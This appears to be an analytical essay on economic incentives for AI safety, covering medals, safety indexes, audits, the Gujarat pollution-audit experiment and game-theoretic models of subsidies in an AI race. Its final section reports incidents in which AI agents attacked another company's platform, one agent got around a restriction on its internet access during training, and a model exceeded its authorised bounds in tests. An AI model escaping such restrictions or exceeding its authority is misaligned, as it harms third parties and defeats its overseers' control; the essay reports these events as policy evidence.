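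INPO can also turn to a regulator. King and Lenox report that it twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected and in one case ordered a shutdown. Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but little changed until 1987, when the Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

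The plants became more reliable after 1979, but the Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement. Its methods may also be hard to apply to AI. Most nuclear plants then belonged to local monopolies, which lost nothing by showing visiting engineers how their plants worked. An AI company would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods. Former employees or a government team could do the inspections instead, though they would have less influence over a chief executive than the heads of other AI companies would.

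Insurance would be harder to copy. Insurers can estimate what a damaged reactor would cost, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price, and such a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay. They could more easily price ordinary losses such as data leaks, but discounts on that coverage would reward protection against those losses, and that protection may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

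### Recognition for AI companies

The table compares four forms of recognition for AI developers on three questions from these cases. Arbel proposed the first two, and the other two already exist.

| Scheme | Who measures | Who pays the assessor | Can a company lose its status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential medal | Arbel names no assessor | He does not say | He proposes no way to withdraw it |
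| Safety leaderboard | An "attestation body" | He does not say | A rival can overtake it |
| AI Safety Index | A panel of outside experts | A non-profit that donors fund | Yes, in each new edition |
| White House accord | The company and an outside auditor | Probably the company | No legally enforceable way |

The medal would be hard to keep scarce. Arbel suggests honouring perhaps three organisations a year, but only a handful of companies build the most capable systems. If six of them competed for three medals, each would win every second year on average without doing anything exceptional. Admitting universities and smaller laboratories would help, and they would probably value the honour more than large developers would. But giving a university the medal for a brilliant paper might not change how any large developer behaves.

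The value of a presidential medal also depends on people trusting the president's judgement. After President Trump's ban on Anthropic, many engineers would doubt that his office could choose a safety winner fairly, whatever the merits of that dispute. An independent panel could choose the winner and the president could present the medal, as long as the White House could not veto the choice.

Researchers care about rankings, so Arbel's leaderboard would probably attract effort. But ranking companies by who solves a safety problem first could make them hurry, and an early solution may fail when tested properly. The attestation body could instead give credit only after independent researchers had reproduced the result and tried for several months to break it. It would also need to withdraw credit if the method later failed. This matters more for safety than for most scientific prizes because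 other companies may be relying on the method.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel gives companies letter grades based on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophic loss of control. Companies do not pay for the grading and, as with crash tests, cannot avoid a bad grade by declining to apply.

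However, the panel cannot inspect a company's laboratories, so it mostly grades what companies disclose. A developer could raise its grade by publishing a better policy without following it, much as chemical companies could adopt a code only on paper. The grades do encourage disclosure, which lets outsiders later compare a company's conduct with its promises. Companies can cite the institute's campaigning to dismiss low grades, but the institute publishes its criteria and evidence, so readers can judge for themselves. There is no good evidence yet on whether the grades affect what customers buy or where engineers choose to work.

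The White House accord looks more like Responsible Care. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the agreement, though Trump called it morally binding and said he would name someone to oversee it.

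Because six of the largest companies all signed, the signature does not help a customer or a recruit choose between them. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish findings that differ between companies. If they only confirm that each company has a committee and a set of controls, the accord will hide the differences, as King and Lenox feared. Much depends on who chooses the auditors, because a company that hires its own can replace one it finds too strict.

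An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this problem in pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator on several hundred factories that had to hire outside auditors. Half kept the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment alone mattered. But these changes would be easy to copy together for AI audits, with a fee on developers financing the central fund.

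California has gone further than the accord by passing laws in 2026 on independent verification of AI and on AI auditors. An earlier bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence is worth far more than a medal, so developers would have a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier, and people harmed by a wrongly certified system would lose part of their legal protection. Independent verification will be much more credible if the state assigns the verifiers, rechecks a sample of their work and dismisses those that approve bad systems.

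Any of these schemes would also have to overcome officials' reluctance to take an honour away, which kept 17 workplaces in OSHA's programme after workers had died there. A label for an AI system could avoid this by expiring after six months, or as soon as the developer makes a major change to the model. The developer would then have to prove that the system still deserved the label, and no official would have to argue for removing it.

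## Subsidising safety when companies race

When governments subsidised solar panels and bought early microchips, they wanted more of the product as soon as possible. With AI safety, they want companies that are competing to be first to take more care. A company can respond to a reward by taking more care, moving faster, or both, and the extra speed may cancel out the extra care.

No government has tested a safety subsidy on companies in such a race, so most of the evidence comes from formal models. These are simplified games in which each company makes the best choice for itself, given what the others do. A model can show that a policy would backfire under certain conditions, but not whether those conditions hold for real companies.

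### What cheaper computing does

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance gives a company a better chance of winning a prize, such as leadership of the market. If any company causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize, and each company may suffer a further loss. Two equations describe what the computing produces:

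performance = B × (performance computing)^β

safety = A × (safety computing)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a score of 9 means a company has a 90% chance of not causing one. A and B measure how productive the company is, while α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The last term, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to keep a system safe as its performance rises.

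When the companies are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both ½ and θ is 2, a company that doubles both kinds of computing cuts its safety score by about 30%. It could avoid this by putting most of the extra computing into safety, but would then risk losing the race.

Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. It could be low, or even negative, where customers refuse to buy an unsafe product, as with driverless cars. Jensen and colleagues cite early evidence that language models become helpful and harmless at similar rates as they grow, but that evidence concerns everyday behaviour, not loss of control. They checked their claims by solving their own model for many sets of numbers and did not prove that the claims always hold, so there may be exceptions.

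### Two companies and three subsidies

An invented example with these equations shows how much the terms of a subsidy matter. Two identical companies compete for a $1 billion prize, and a unit of computing costs $1 million. As before, α and β are ½ and θ is 2. B is 1 and A is 121.5, so each company's safety score is 121.5 × √(safety computing) ÷ (performance computing). If there is a disaster, the companies lose the prize but nothing more.

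The table shows what each company buys once neither can gain by changing its plans. In the last row, a company gets the discount only if its own chance of causing a disaster is 5% or less. Costs and expected profits are in millions of dollars.

| Subsidy | Performance computing | Safety computing | Chance of a disaster | Total cost to government | Profit per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 20 | 19.0% | 0 | 324 |
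| All computing at half price | 106 | 45 | 21.7% | 151 | 316 |
| Safety computing at half price | 69 | 36 | 16.5% | 36 | 331 |
| All computing at half price, if verified safe | 58 | 84 | 9.8% | 142 | 380 |

With the general subsidy, about two-thirds of the extra computing goes into performance. Safety computing more than doubles, but the risk still rises because the faster systems are so much harder to keep safe. Both companies speed up by the same amount, so each still has an even chance of winning, but the prize is less likely to survive. Each company therefore ends up slightly poorer, even though the government pays it $75 million.

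The conditional subsidy has the opposite effect on speed. A company that improves its performance must buy more safety computing to stay under the 5% limit, so it buys slightly less performance computing than it would with no subsidy. Neither company wants to refuse the offer, because a company that refused while its rival accepted would expect a profit of only about $351 million.

The subsidy that covers only safety computing is the closest of the three to the tax credits proposed for AI safety research. It reduces the risk, but each company also buys 13% more performance computing because it can go faster with less danger of losing the prize.

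Jensen's summary of an unpublished follow-up paper, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, reports that subsidies conditional on a certified level of safety, and penalties for missing that level, can be much more cost-effective than a subsidy restricted to safety research. The example supports this only if the government avoids overpaying. As shown, the conditional subsidy costs about $15 million per percentage point of risk removed, compared with $14 million for the safety subsidy. If the government charged each company $25 million for certification, both companies would still take part and the cost would fall to about $10 million per point.

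All this assumes that somebody can measure a 5% chance of disaster. A company that could get the certificate without meeting the limit would have half-price computing with no conditions, and the result would be closer to the second row of the table. An inspector could verify spending on safety more easily than safety itself, but subsidising that spending, as in the third row, has a much smaller effect.

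### Helping the more cautious company

If a government instead subsidises only the company with the best safety record, it can make a disaster more likely. Suppose the cautious company has a 98% chance of avoiding a disaster and its rival has a 90% chance, so the chance that both avoid one is about 88%. A subsidy raises the cautious company's chance to 99%, but its rival, now falling behind, cuts corners and drops to 85%. The combined chance falls to about 84%. The cautious company was already so safe that further improvement could not make up for its rival's decline.

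These numbers are invented, but Jensen and colleagues find the same pattern when either company can cause a disaster and one fears it more than the other. For many values in their model, subsidising the less cautious company is safer. That company's lead then reduces the pressure to rush, and the cautious company won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

The answer changes if "cautious" means believing that safety is difficult to achieve. If the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious company is better. When the two companies' beliefs are closer together, the better choice is unclear, and sometimes the safest policy is to subsidise neither.

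In the model, a large enough subsidy to any one company makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals give up any real hope of winning and it can concentrate on safety. This holds only if the prize does not depend on how good the winning system is. A real monopolist could still earn more from a more capable system. The government would also have created a monopoly in a very powerful technology.

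In the follow-up paper's scheme, the subsidy is open to any company that will meet the safety level after receiving it, which avoids the problem of choosing a company. A careful company cannot qualify on its past record and then speed up, and its rival can respond by qualifying too instead of cutting corners. Arbel's proposal to favour companies that lead on safety would therefore work better as a fixed standard open to every company than as a reward for whichever one is ahead.

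### Does better safety make companies go faster?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies and finds a similar tendency to speed up. Each company chooses what share of its computing to use for making AI more capable. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but an accident at any company destroys the prize for all of them.

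A company accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger, measured as accumulated hazard, by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later income, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value, and *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds of winning the prize. With Gan's numbers, the danger would have to fall by 8.3 percentage points for each month of delay. If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, a fall of 0.25 points would be enough.

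Gan then assumes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the companies kept to their original pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of computing they use for capability from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. In another calculation, every company has to raise the share of computing it uses for safety from 5% to 25%. The companies then use all the rest for capability, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%.

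The 75% starting point comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses it only for illustration, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size. In both calculations, the companies speed up, but the benefit of the extra safety outweighs the harm from the added speed.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic about safety research. In their model, two companies each choose a speed between zero and a maximum, while a safety line advances at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum. There is no danger while both companies stay behind the line, but once either crosses it, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time.

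A company's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrinks at a rate *β* as its rival's improves. Let *g* be the line's speed as a fraction of the maximum speed. If the danger beyond the line is constant, two companies at the line are better off keeping pace with it than racing together when the yearly danger exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). For example, if racing together would raise both companies' profits by 20% a year and the line moves at half the maximum speed, the danger must exceed 10% a year. If research moves the line at three-quarters of the maximum speed, the threshold falls to 5% because the companies give up less by waiting.

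That condition does not guarantee restraint, since one company might still gain by overtaking the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when the danger is low, and that racing together is no longer stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, they can either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Better safety research makes companies race faster in Gan's model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it makes restraint easier to sustain. Companies that would otherwise race at full speed may then slow down to the pace at which the line moves. Only companies already keeping to that pace speed up, and they can do so safely because they never cross the line. A subsidy for safety research is therefore more attractive if researchers can say where the line is, which nobody can currently do for frontier AI.

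### Rewards and punishments between rivals

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) treat the speed of safe companies as a benefit, whereas Jensen and colleagues treat faster development as a danger in itself. In the 2020 model, companies develop AI either safely or unsafely and tend to copy whichever approach earns more. A safe company pays an extra cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one moves at a higher speed *s*. The first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner loses everything with probability *p*.

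For the companies as a group, safe development is better when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But they tend to choose it only when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between the two thresholds, all the companies would be better off if they developed safely, but most of them end up developing unsafely.

Safe companies can respond by rewarding each other, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Suppose each reward adds *u* to the recipient's speed and takes *v* from the giver's. In an even mix of companies that give such rewards and unsafe companies, the rewarding ones do better when *p* is greater than 1 − (1 + *u* − *v*)/(3*s*). With *u* at 3 and *v* at 1.5, the threshold falls from 78% to 44%. These rewards both encourage safe choices and speed up development.

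Alternatively, safe companies can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for instance by refusing to work with them. Han and colleagues find that this usually reduces unsafe conduct more than rewards do, and it can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. But very effective punishment also discourages unsafe development when *p* is below 33% and companies would gain from taking the risk. Rewards don't have this drawback, so Han and colleagues prefer them when the size of the risk is unknown.

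This advice doesn't transfer easily to catastrophic risk. In the model, a disaster hurts only the company that took the risk, so companies can be right to take that risk when *p* is low. If the disaster would also harm millions of other people, a much smaller *p* would justify punishment. The model also assumes that a safe company stays safe however fast it goes. If speed itself creates danger, as Jensen and colleagues assume, a reward that speeds up safe companies could make them less safe.

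The rewards also come from rival companies, not from a government. Companies that accept rewards without giving any always do better than those that give them, so few keep giving. A government could provide the rewards instead, perhaps by offering certified companies quicker permits, but it would then be subsidising speed and would need to know that the certificate still showed a company was safe at the higher speed.

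### Paying the inspectors

Conditional rewards depend on inspectors who have a reason to inspect carefully. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators and the government pays those regulators. A regulator chooses between good and poor inspection methods, and the companies see its choice before deciding how safe to be.

Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to keep companies safe. Suppose good methods cost a regulator one unit more than poor ones. When companies see a regulator using good methods, they behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses one unit. A regulator with poor methods also catches nobody, but loses nothing. Regulators therefore choose poor methods, and companies go back to behaving unsafely.

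Bova and colleagues would instead pay every regulator a fee, *g*, and take it back if the regulator missed unsafe conduct that it should have caught. A regulator with good methods deters the companies from unsafe conduct and so keeps the fee. It earns more than it would with poor methods when *g* is greater than *c*/(1 − *q*²), where *c* is the extra cost of good methods and *q* is the chance that poor methods catch an unsafe company. If good methods cost 1 more and poor methods never catch anyone, a fee of 1.2 leaves a regulator with 0.2 if it uses good methods and nothing if it uses poor ones.

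However, the government has to find out later what the regulator missed. Dangerous tendencies that have not yet caused harm are harder to find than common faults, and reclaiming a fee after a catastrophe would be pointless. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need its own staff to recheck a sample of systems. Their argument applies to whoever certifies companies for a safety subsidy, but it doesn't show how the companies would respond to the money.

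### When customers pay for safety

Some safety work needs little subsidy because customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. In one example, the businesses are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. Bad advice would damage the agencies' own reputations, so they invest in safety training themselves and will pay the provider more for a safer model.

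Each business has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. If a business wants 100 units of safety and the provider supplies 60, the business adds 40. If a subsidy persuades the provider to supply 80, the business adds only 20. The total stays at 100, so the subsidy is a windfall that adds no safety. The government would do better to subsidise the businesses, which would raise their target. Once the provider supplies all the safety the businesses want, the subsidy should go to the provider.

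Tsoy's formula for the target is (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)), where *λ* is the cost of safety training, *b* measures how much a business loses from accidents that training could prevent, *A* measures how strongly its profit depends on its costs, and *β* measures how quickly training reduces accidents. If *β* is 1, a subsidy that halves the cost of training raises the target by 41%, as do fines that double the loss from accidents. The subsidy costs the government money and raises profits, while the fines reduce profits and might discourage businesses from using AI.

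An audit can instead enforce a minimum level of safety. If the agencies already want a level of 100, a minimum of 90 changes nothing, while a minimum of 120 raises safety without any spending on subsidies. A minimum that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which makes audits and fines look better than they would be in practice.

Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it leaves out the race to build the most capable system. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The paper is therefore a better guide to where a safety subsidy would be wasted than to where one is needed.

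### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The company changed that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

This is roughly how a company would behave if it believed models like Gan's. When one of the three companies in Gan's model slows almost to a stop, the others reduce the share of computing they devote to capability from 50% to only 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three. The new condition also resembles the restrained behaviour that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which a leader pauses at a chosen distance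 past the safety line and a company that is behind always races.

But the resemblance doesn't prove that competition caused the change. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline over military use of Claude, so the company was under other pressures too. Removing the promise shows that Anthropic no longer wanted to be bound to stop alone, but it doesn't show that the company then developed AI any faster.

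In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI says it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

In September an agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools, such as web access. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in tests.

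These pauses are evidence against the simplest view of the race, in which no company slows down unless its rivals do. However, OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had already harmed another company, and customers would be reluctant to trust a model that exceeds its authority. Tsoy's businesses would also pay to fix a fault like that. The pauses don't show that OpenAI would stop for a danger that had not yet embarrassed it and would mostly harm other people.

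They also can't show how much competition mattered, because nobody knows how long OpenAI would have paused if it had no rivals. A pause in one kind of training may not slow a company much if its engineers can work on something else. Outsiders learn about the pauses companies announce but rarely about decisions to speed up. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because one can build a larger lead before the others notice.

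The leaders of several AI companies supported Amodei's call in September to slow the pace of development. That suggests they might accept a limit that applied to all of them, although supporting one in public is easy. The White House accord that six companies signed later that month contains no such limit. In Gan's model, the accord's audits could reduce the danger by improving safety, but each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

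No government paid for any of these pauses, so they don't show whether a subsidy would work. A subsidy for pausing would have been a windfall for OpenAI, and it might have led other companies to announce ambitious training runs just to be paid for postponing them. A government that tried a subsidy would learn more if it required recipients to report how much computing power they used for capability work and for safety work, starting well before the first payment. It could then see whether the payments had led to more safety work or to faster capability development.
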